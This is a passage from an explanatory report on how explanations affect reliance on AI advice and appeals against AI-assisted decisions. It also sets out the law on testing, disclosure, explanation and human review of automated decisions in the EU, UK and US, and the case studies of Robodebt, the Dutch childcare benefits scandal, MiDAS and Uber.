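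The second experiment tested three ways of making people more careful. In it, 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. Some saw a permanent warning about relying on the model, some saw highlights on the words the model was uncertain about, and some received advice that implied an answer without stating it.

All three measures reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also became more suspicious of correct answers. In some conditions, participants grew more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

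In the loan officer's table, the explanations moved people from the "rejects" column to the "follows" column, and the warnings moved them back. Neither helped people much in treating the two rows differently.

Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after its accuracy dropped. This result may be compatible with the other one, because readers can check the steps of a puzzle's solution, whereas an explanation of an unfamiliar fact may contain nothing they can check.

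### When explanations have helped

Explanations are most promising when they make a model's output easy to check. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which overreliance fell and overall performance improved when researchers designed explanations to make the output on a particular task easier to verify. A busy person has little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the original task.

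In the refused loan, someone can check the co-signer's age in the proof trace against an identity card, but nothing in the file lets them check the contributions that SHAP gave to age and income. Proof traces should therefore help more than feature attributions, although none of these experiments tested proof traces.

Cited sources probably help for the same reason, since readers can open them. They also match what people ask for. Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *Where is this coming from?*, held focus groups about AI tools for pregnancy information with 24 people, including pregnant women, midwives and community health workers. The groups disagreed about which sources were credible but agreed that they wanted transparency and some recourse when a tool fails. These findings are about preferences, and the features people prefer don't always improve their decisions.

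The same caution applies to ratings of explanations, because someone who is satisfied with an explanation may still accept a wrong diagnosis. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual explanations above LIME and another attribution method for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

#### Telling people how reliable the model is

An accuracy figure can be more useful than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses another hotel-review experiment, by Lai and Tan. It distinguishes two kinds of loss: one from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and one from following it in the wrong cases. The first was similar whether people saw heatmaps of influential words or a statement of the model's accuracy, but the second was smaller for people who saw the accuracy. The paper suggests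 this is because a heatmap doesn't show how often the model's recommendations are correct.

People may still adjust their reliance on a model too little when they believe it is less accurate. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman cites, participants who believed a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who believed it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

Training doesn't always help either. Buijsman also cites a study of 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, which is now long out of date. On a business problem that the model handled badly, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. Users who had first received a short training session did 29% worse, compared with 16% for users who hadn't. Buijsman thinks the consultants put in less effort and copied the output more readily.

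#### What the failures might mean

Buijsman reasonably objects to treating these failures as evidence against explanation in general. In several studies where attributions or counterfactuals didn't improve decisions, they also didn't help people predict what the model would do with new inputs. If the participants didn't understand the model, the studies can't show how understanding it would have affected their decisions.

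That is a good reason to keep developing better methods. But a hospital buying a system now will get an existing method, and it shouldn't count a heatmap as a safeguard until its own staff have used it to catch errors.

Readers also need to know something about the task. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they have little basis for judging whether a highlighted word is a good clue. But knowledge isn't enough. The clinicians in the JAMA study presumably knew that bone density doesn't indicate pneumonia.

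### Trust and appeals among decision subjects

A decision subject has usually received a decision already and must choose whether to accept it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third read neither. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives these averages on seven-point scales:

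| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

These are sizeable changes for a short text. But if the scales run from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, explanations only moved cognitive trust from clear distrust to roughly neutral, and people still leaned towards appealing.

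The researchers attribute the increase in trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts have good reason to want people to feel respected. It is harder to say whether people with strong grounds for an appeal are also less likely to bring one.

The reported results don't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones, so they can't show that people appealed less only when they should. The process explanation, a general account of how the AI works, contained nothing about whether the particular ruling was right, yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the outcome explanation did. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from receiving any explanation at all, and the same process explanation could accompany a mistaken ruling.

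Suppose courts issue 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of which are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for everyone, the courts avoid 90 appeals against correct rulings, but 10 more wrong rulings go unchallenged. A court that looked only at its caseload would count all 100 avoided appeals as a success. An explanation that helped people judge whether their ruling was correct would lower the appeal rate for correct rulings and raise it for wrong ones.

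#### Causal explanations and justifications

Reasons can also affect how fair a decision seems, though a decision that seems fair may still be unlawful. In an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether they came from a person or a machine. Automated decisions normally seemed less fair than human ones, but sufficiently individualized reasons removed most of that gap.

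Testing Kolářová and Schmude's argument that decision subjects need justifications more than technical explanations would require a different comparison. Both explanations in the Dublin experiment described the AI, and neither gave the legal grounds for the ruling.

A suitable test could use the loan policy. Half the participants would receive a refusal that the policy permits, and half would receive one that it forbids. Within each half, some would read how much age and income affected the score, and others would read the relevant rules and facts. The better explanation would produce the larger difference in appeals between forbidden and permitted refusals.

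The full rules should do well in such a test. A letter that cited only R1 might do worse than no letter, because it would leave out the exception for co-signers.

### Vignettes and paid participants

Most of these experiments leave out the consequences of a wrong decision, which affect how people decide in practice. In the first hotel-review experiment, participants earned an extra 12 cents for each correct answer, and nobody was harmed when they were wrong. They also had to give their own answer before seeing the model's, which may itself reduce overreliance, whereas many workplaces show the recommendation first.

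Also, half of that model's advice was wrong. A model that errs once in 50 cases tests a person's attention differently, because they might see only good advice for days before the first mistake.

Vignettes could overstate or understate the harm of bad advice. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and so might catch an error that a doctor reading a vignette would miss. But the doctor on the ward may also be tired and have ten other patients waiting, which could make errors harder to catch. Decision subjects find it much easier to imagine losing a case than to lose one, and they can say they would appeal without spending the time and money a real appeal takes.

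The recruiters' task was the closest to ordinary work, since they were professionals paid to do a familiar kind of screening. They had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone, though, which gave Dell'Acqua a correct answer to score them against but left out most of what recruiters normally consider.

An organisation can avoid several of these problems by running a trial on its own cases. A lender could show explanations to its officers for a random half of applications, then have experts decide a sample of the same applications without seeing the model's output. Comparing the officers' decisions with the experts' would fill in all four cells of the loan officer's table, with and without explanations. The sample would need to include plenty of cases where the experts disagree with the model, because a random sample of a good model's output might contain too few mistakes to show whether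 officers catch them.

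## What the law requires

A lender can choose whether to run a trial like that, but depending on the country, the law may require it to test its model, tell applicants about the model, explain a refusal or let a person review the refusal. Some of the most detailed duties don't apply yet.

| Law | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | May 2018 |
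| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit, hiring and benefits | Providers and deployers of the system | 2 December 2027 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties for regulated products such as medical devices | Providers and deployers of the system | 2 August 2028 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 on explanation | Deployers | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the Act |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | February 2026 |
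| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | 1970s |
| California: rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses | January 2027 |

In the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both a provider and a deployer.

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

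### Testing before use

The AI Act puts most of the duty to test on providers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the Act with the recent changes marked. Providers of high-risk systems must have written procedures for testing and validating them before, during and after development. Each system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must state the accuracy measured and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

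The Act leaves the details to technical standards and doesn't set a pass mark itself. Those standards were late, which was one reason for the postponement. Providers must also put each system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For credit, hiring and benefits systems, providers carry out this check themselves.

Some deployers have a separate duty to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must then report the results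 to the authority that supervises AI systems.

A lender that took this seriously would probably notice the risk to older borrowers. But these provisions don't clearly require the lender to check each output against its own policy, so a system could pass every test and still produce the forbidden refusal in the loan case. The Act mainly requires functional and empirical validation. It covers normative validation only in part, through the assessment of fundamental rights and the duty to look for discriminatory bias.

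#### Data for detecting bias

A lender can't compare approval rates across ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, where using the data is strictly necessary.

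The extended exception removes a common excuse for not testing for bias. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the exception states that it creates no obligation to test. Organisations can therefore still choose not to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

#### Systems already in use

If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the Act's duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that a provider that has lawfully sold even one copy by then can keep selling the same model unchanged without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

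A lender could therefore install a model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption also gives the lender a reason not to redesign the model, even if its predictions get worse as the economy changes.

#### When an explanation replaces a test

In US medicine, being able to explain a recommendation can help exempt software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Under a 2016 federal statute, software that supports clinicians' decisions isn't a device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so an AI system that reads chest X-rays is still a device, however well it explains its findings.

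The exclusion makes sense for a program that cites a published guideline and the patient's test results, because a doctor can check both. It is riskier when the doctor could review the basis for a recommendation but is unlikely to. The statute concerns whether the software is intended to make that review possible, and the experiments in the previous section show that people often accept wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

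### Telling people that a model is involved

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses fully automated decisions with serious effects must tell the person affected. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects the data, and the person can ask for the same information later.

Regulators enforce this duty. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform its drivers properly, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, the CNIL.

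From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers to inform people when a high-risk system on the Act's list makes a decision about them or helps somebody else make it. A lender could therefore no longer withhold this information because a loan officer makes the final decision. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to disclose that a model produced them.

### Explaining a decision

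Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps to interpret a law but creates no rights on its own. In a 2025 case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question.

#### The phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't afford the payments. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how the assessment worked. The firm gave her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". This explanation was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

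An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain more. The company gave no further explanation, and the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also thought the company would have to disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check this information.

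In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation", because people can't contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

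In its ruling, the CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

A single counterfactual may still fall short, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. "You would have been approved on €2,800 a month" doesn't reveal that the lender's model used age. The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, and a lender that sends out LIME or SHAP explanations of an opaque model might struggle to prove that they are faithful.

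CK couldn't have shown on her own that the explanation she was given was wrong. She needed a court, an expert and more than five years, and the 2025 judgment then sent the case back to the court in Vienna. The right to an explanation is now clear, but few people would pursue it that far over €10 a month.

#### When a person takes the decision

The right that the CJEU recognised concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the remaining cases, in which a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of" a listed high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision".

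The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also leaves out most medical AI, which counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI reading of an X-ray would have to seek an explanation under other laws.

On the wording of the Act, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave that date before the Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

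Article 86 may not be much use yet. The rule that classifies listed systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a lender could argue that none of them will count as high-risk until December 2027. A lender with an older system has a second argument, because such systems are exempt from "this Regulation" as a whole. Applicants can reply that if lawmakers had wanted to postpone Article 86, they would have included it among the postponed provisions. Both readings are reasonable, and a court will probably have to choose between them.

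Enforcement is also patchy. When the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline after the Omnibus, only a few countries had told the European Commission which authority would be their main contact for the Act, and several had not yet appointed one.

#### Refused credit in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

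A lender must give its real reasons, even if they look odd. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, it must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even though the applicant may not see how that relates to creditworthiness. But the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

For credit scores, the commentary allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the reason given for the same refusal. In the invented scoring formula, the average applicant is 40 and earns €2,000, so the refused applicant scored 18 points below average on age and 4 above on income, and the reason would be age. If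 the people who only just pass are 58 on average and earn €2,800, the applicant matches them on age but scores 4 points lower on income, so the reason would be income.

SHAP has the same problem when its baseline changes. A lender that does not want to mention age has an incentive to pick the second comparison, and the applicant could not tell this from the notice.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders can't escape the duty by using algorithms too complex to understand. The bureau's guidance has been unstable since then, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once. The duty doesn't depend on the guidance, because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

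#### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses that use it must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Anyone affected can ask how the system processed their data and how the business used the output. The state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, so job applicants and tenants are likely to benefit more than people applying to a bank for a loan.

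The position in Colorado is less settled. The state passed its own law, SB 26-189, in 2026, but an order limits its enforcement.

The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on fully automated decisions. In the EU, an organisation can make such a decision with serious effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that UK organisations can now also rely on their legitimate interests. They must still give people information about the decision and a way to contest it, including human review. UK courts aren't bound by the CJEU's 2025 judgment, so they could accept a less detailed explanation than EU courts.

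#### What would count for the refused loan

The following answers are invented, and no court has approved them, but they show how much the legal standards differ. The California example assumes that the state's rules cover the lender.

| Law | What the person must receive | An answer that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | "We scored your age and income. Each year over 40 cost you a point, and the model would have approved you on €2,800 a month." |
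| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | "The model recommended refusal because of your low score, and a loan officer agreed." |
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | "Income" |
| California | How the system processed their data and how the business used the output | "The model scored your age and income, and we refuse anyone who scores below 0." |

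The GDPR answer is the most informative, and the applicant could use it to spot a wrong income in the file. The American answer is the shortest, but every refused applicant is entitled to it and it arrives within weeks, whereas CK had to request the GDPR answer and then sue for it.

All four answers describe the model accurately, but none would tell the applicant that the lender's policy forbade the refusal.

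#### Simpler models, or none

An organisation that can't explain its model may have to replace it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, moved in March 2026 from a score with about 250 attributes to one with 12. An agency can show a person how each of 12 attributes affected their score, which would be impractical with 250. Whether the simpler score predicts defaults as well is a separate question that matters to both SCHUFA's customers and the people it scores.

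A draft that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026 reportedly suggests that decisions made by opaque language models may be practically impossible to explain. If so, organisations in the EU shouldn't let such models make decisions of this kind on their own, since the CJEU doesn't accept complexity as an excuse for not explaining them.

"Practically impossible" may be a little too strong. A lender can rerun the model with a different age and report how often the recommendation changed, the kind of information the CJEU suggested could be enough. But a few such tests would be a weak basis for claiming to have explained the principles the model actually applied.

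### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this defence, because it generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this general exclusion. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person can see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the twelve months of scores that CK's expert wanted.

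This is a sensible compromise, because somebody independent can at least check whether the explanation is true. However, the person affected has to trust that check and may get only part of the information. The check also takes time, so a company that claims a trade secret can delay an explanation until it is no longer useful. For example, a customer who needs a phone will probably have bought one elsewhere by then.

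California doesn't require businesses to disclose trade secrets in their explanations. US credit law largely avoids the risk of exposing trade secrets because it requires so little detail, and naming "income" as the reason for a denial reveals almost nothing about a lender's formula.

### Where the law requires a justification

The duties described so far are mostly duties to explain, but some older areas of law require organisations to justify what they decide.

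Public authorities often have to state their legal grounds. Under Germany's general law on administrative procedure, a written decision must normally include the main facts and legal reasons. A claimant refused a benefit can then compare the rule with the facts, as with the proof trace in the loan case. The same law lets an authority omit reasons from decisions it produces with automatic equipment, if the circumstances don't call for them. Lawmakers presumably had routine notices in mind, but an exception for automated decisions is hard to defend where a claimant could lose their income.

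If a lender's model gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, and this puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, EU discrimination law requires the lender to show that it has a legitimate aim and that its method is appropriate and necessary. The burden of proof moves to the lender once the claimant has presented facts that suggest discrimination. Statistical comparisons between groups can supply those facts, but an applicant who has seen only their own file will rarely have such comparisons.

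US credit law also limits which reasons are acceptable. Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but not to count it against anyone aged 62 or over. The invented formula takes off a point for every year above 40, so it would break this rule for a 62-year-old, but it might be lawful for the 58-year-old applicant. A notice that gives "age" as the reason would be accurate in both cases, and the applicants would need to know the rule to see that only one of them has grounds for complaint.

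The FDA's condition that doctors be able to review the basis for a treatment recommendation comes closer to requiring a justification than most rules about explanation do. To review that basis, a doctor needs the medical reasons for the recommendation, which a list of the inputs that affected a score won't provide.

### Review by a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a contract or explicit consent permits such a decision, the organisation must offer human intervention and let the person express a view and contest the decision. When a law permits the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

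The word "solely" lets organisations easily avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. Courts and regulators have responded by examining who, or what, actually made the decision.

#### A score can be a decision

In December 2023, the CJEU ruled on whether a credit score can itself be an automated decision (C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a woman a low score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

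Without this rule, applicants could be left without an explanation from either company, because the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything. The judgment makes the agency answerable for the score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

The case concerned a score that one company sold to another. The same reasoning seems to extend easily to a lender whose staff draw strongly on its own model, though the court didn't say so directly.

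#### Uber's drivers

The largest fine for automated decisions is the 825 million euros that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber for automated blocks that cut drivers off from their work. A French human rights organisation had complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its main European office in Amsterdam. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the decision covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent.

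In August 2026, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that no human had taken part in these decisions, and that they seriously affected the drivers, who couldn't earn money through Uber while blocked. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

Uber disputes the finding and has appealed, so a court may still reduce or cancel the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine, and Mills & Reeve put it at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

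Even if the decision stands, it won't settle how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. The fine may deter other companies, but it came six years after the complaint, too late to help a driver who lost an income in 2020 and needed somebody to review the case that week.

#### What makes review meaningful

Cases in which a person reviews the system's recommendation only briefly are harder. A National Law Review commentary on the Uber decision advises that nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR, and that the reviewer should have enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. This is a lawyer's interpretation, but newer laws have adopted similar tests.

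The UK act treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement. California's rules are more specific and require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a reviewer meets this test, the technology no longer counts as replacing human judgement, and the business doesn't have to give the notice or the explanation. An applicant whose case is reviewed by a human could therefore get no explanation of what the model contributed.

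The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply even when a person makes the final decision. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. The Act has no similar rule for loans or benefits.

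The Omnibus weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they now only have to support the development of this knowledge and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

All these tests require a reviewer to be able to catch mistakes, but a reviewer who is able to may still miss them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study could override their system but often misjudged when to do so. Warnings about overreliance have had mixed results, so a duty to keep reviewers aware of it probably won't change much.

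A regulator could learn more from reviewers' past decisions than from their job descriptions. If a validation study shows that about 10% of the system's recommendations are wrong, and the lender's staff have approved the last 1,000 unchanged, the review is almost certainly nominal. A high rate of changes wouldn't prove that the review works, because staff might be changing correct recommendations. The regulator would also need a sample of decisions checked by independent experts, and none of these laws clearly requires a lender to collect one.

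## What goes wrong without validation and explanation

Governments were automating decisions about individuals long before most of these laws existed. Courts, auditors or parliaments have investigated three of these systems in detail: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, and Michigan's MiDAS. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, while the other two systems applied simple programmed rules.

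### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged income was higher and the person didn't explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

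Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. A hypothetical benefit might pay A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 would cut the payment to A$200, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, for a person who owed nothing.

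Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

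Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Murphy gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

#### The missing legal check

The law based many benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, the social services department's own lawyers advised that averaging income might not be consistent with this. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Justice Beach (2026) sets out this history in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia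 (Robodebt settlement)*, quoting at length from the inquiry. The government went ahead even though somebody had compared the plan with the law and found the conflict.

The court declared in 2021 that a debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government's only evidence that the person had earned more than they reported was averaged tax data. Averaging might still be defensible for someone whose payslips showed the same wage every fortnight. A program could have enforced this legal limit by blocking every debt that had no evidence behind it except the average.

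The letters also didn't explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they didn't include a phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Recipients therefore couldn't tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out.

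A better letter could easily have said, "We divided your yearly pay by 26." That explanation is short, accurate and more faithful than most explanations of a machine-learning model, and it would have helped many people object that they hadn't worked all year. But it wouldn't have told them that the law required their actual income, or made the debt lawful. The government would still have needed to check whether it was allowed to calculate debts this way.

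#### Discovery and redress

Individuals won cases against the averaging method at a tribunal, but the government kept using it. According to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government stopped only after a class action and a test case in the Federal Court, which found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, then investigated what ministers and officials had known.

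The first settlement, in 2021, was worth about A$112 million. In June 2026, Beach approved another of up to A$548.5 million. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for more by documenting their losses. The scheme also covers some bereaved people, because the debts contributed to deaths. The last payments are due in July 2028.

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

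### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare allowances as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that this had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing rule that left many families deep in debt. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove they had paid €200 of their own share might have to repay all of it. Officials had read this rule into the law, and the country's highest administrative court accepted their reading until October 2019.

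A machine-learning model scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly.

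The model caused only part of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and people applied the all-or-nothing rule to families whether or not the model had flagged them. A legal review of the model's inputs could have caught the use of nationality, but only a review of the policy itself could have established that demanding €10,000 over a missing €200 was disproportionate.

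Parents struggled to find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received mostly blacked-out pages. A persistent lawyer, a 2017 report by the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the scandal to light. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

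### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. For almost two years, the system decided many fraud cases without human review. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount.

MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the claimants' allegations. One method was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, the same mistake Australia made. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud.

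Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and neither an averaged income nor an unanswered message proves that intention. The agency needed a legal check on what counted as proof. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and overturned 93% of them, so even a small accuracy test would have exposed the problem. Decisions with some human involvement were more reliable, but 44% were still overturned.

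Claimants, legal clinics and a 2015 federal lawsuit brought the errors to public attention, and the state's auditor general criticised the agency in 2016. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages over due process violations, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

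### Accountability needs reasons and records

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can question the actor and pass judgement (summarised in Goldsmith and Yang, 2025, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*). A forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or the public.

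Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review research on accountability from several fields. They cite Thomas Schillemans's account, which divides the process into three phases. First the actor provides information about what it did, then the actor and the forum debate it, and finally the forum reaches a judgement and may impose sanctions.

A failure in the first phase damages the other two. A Robodebt recipient who didn't know about the averaging could hardly argue against it, and a tribunal can't assess a reason nobody has given. The Cabinet was also a forum, and it received a false account of how the government would calculate income.

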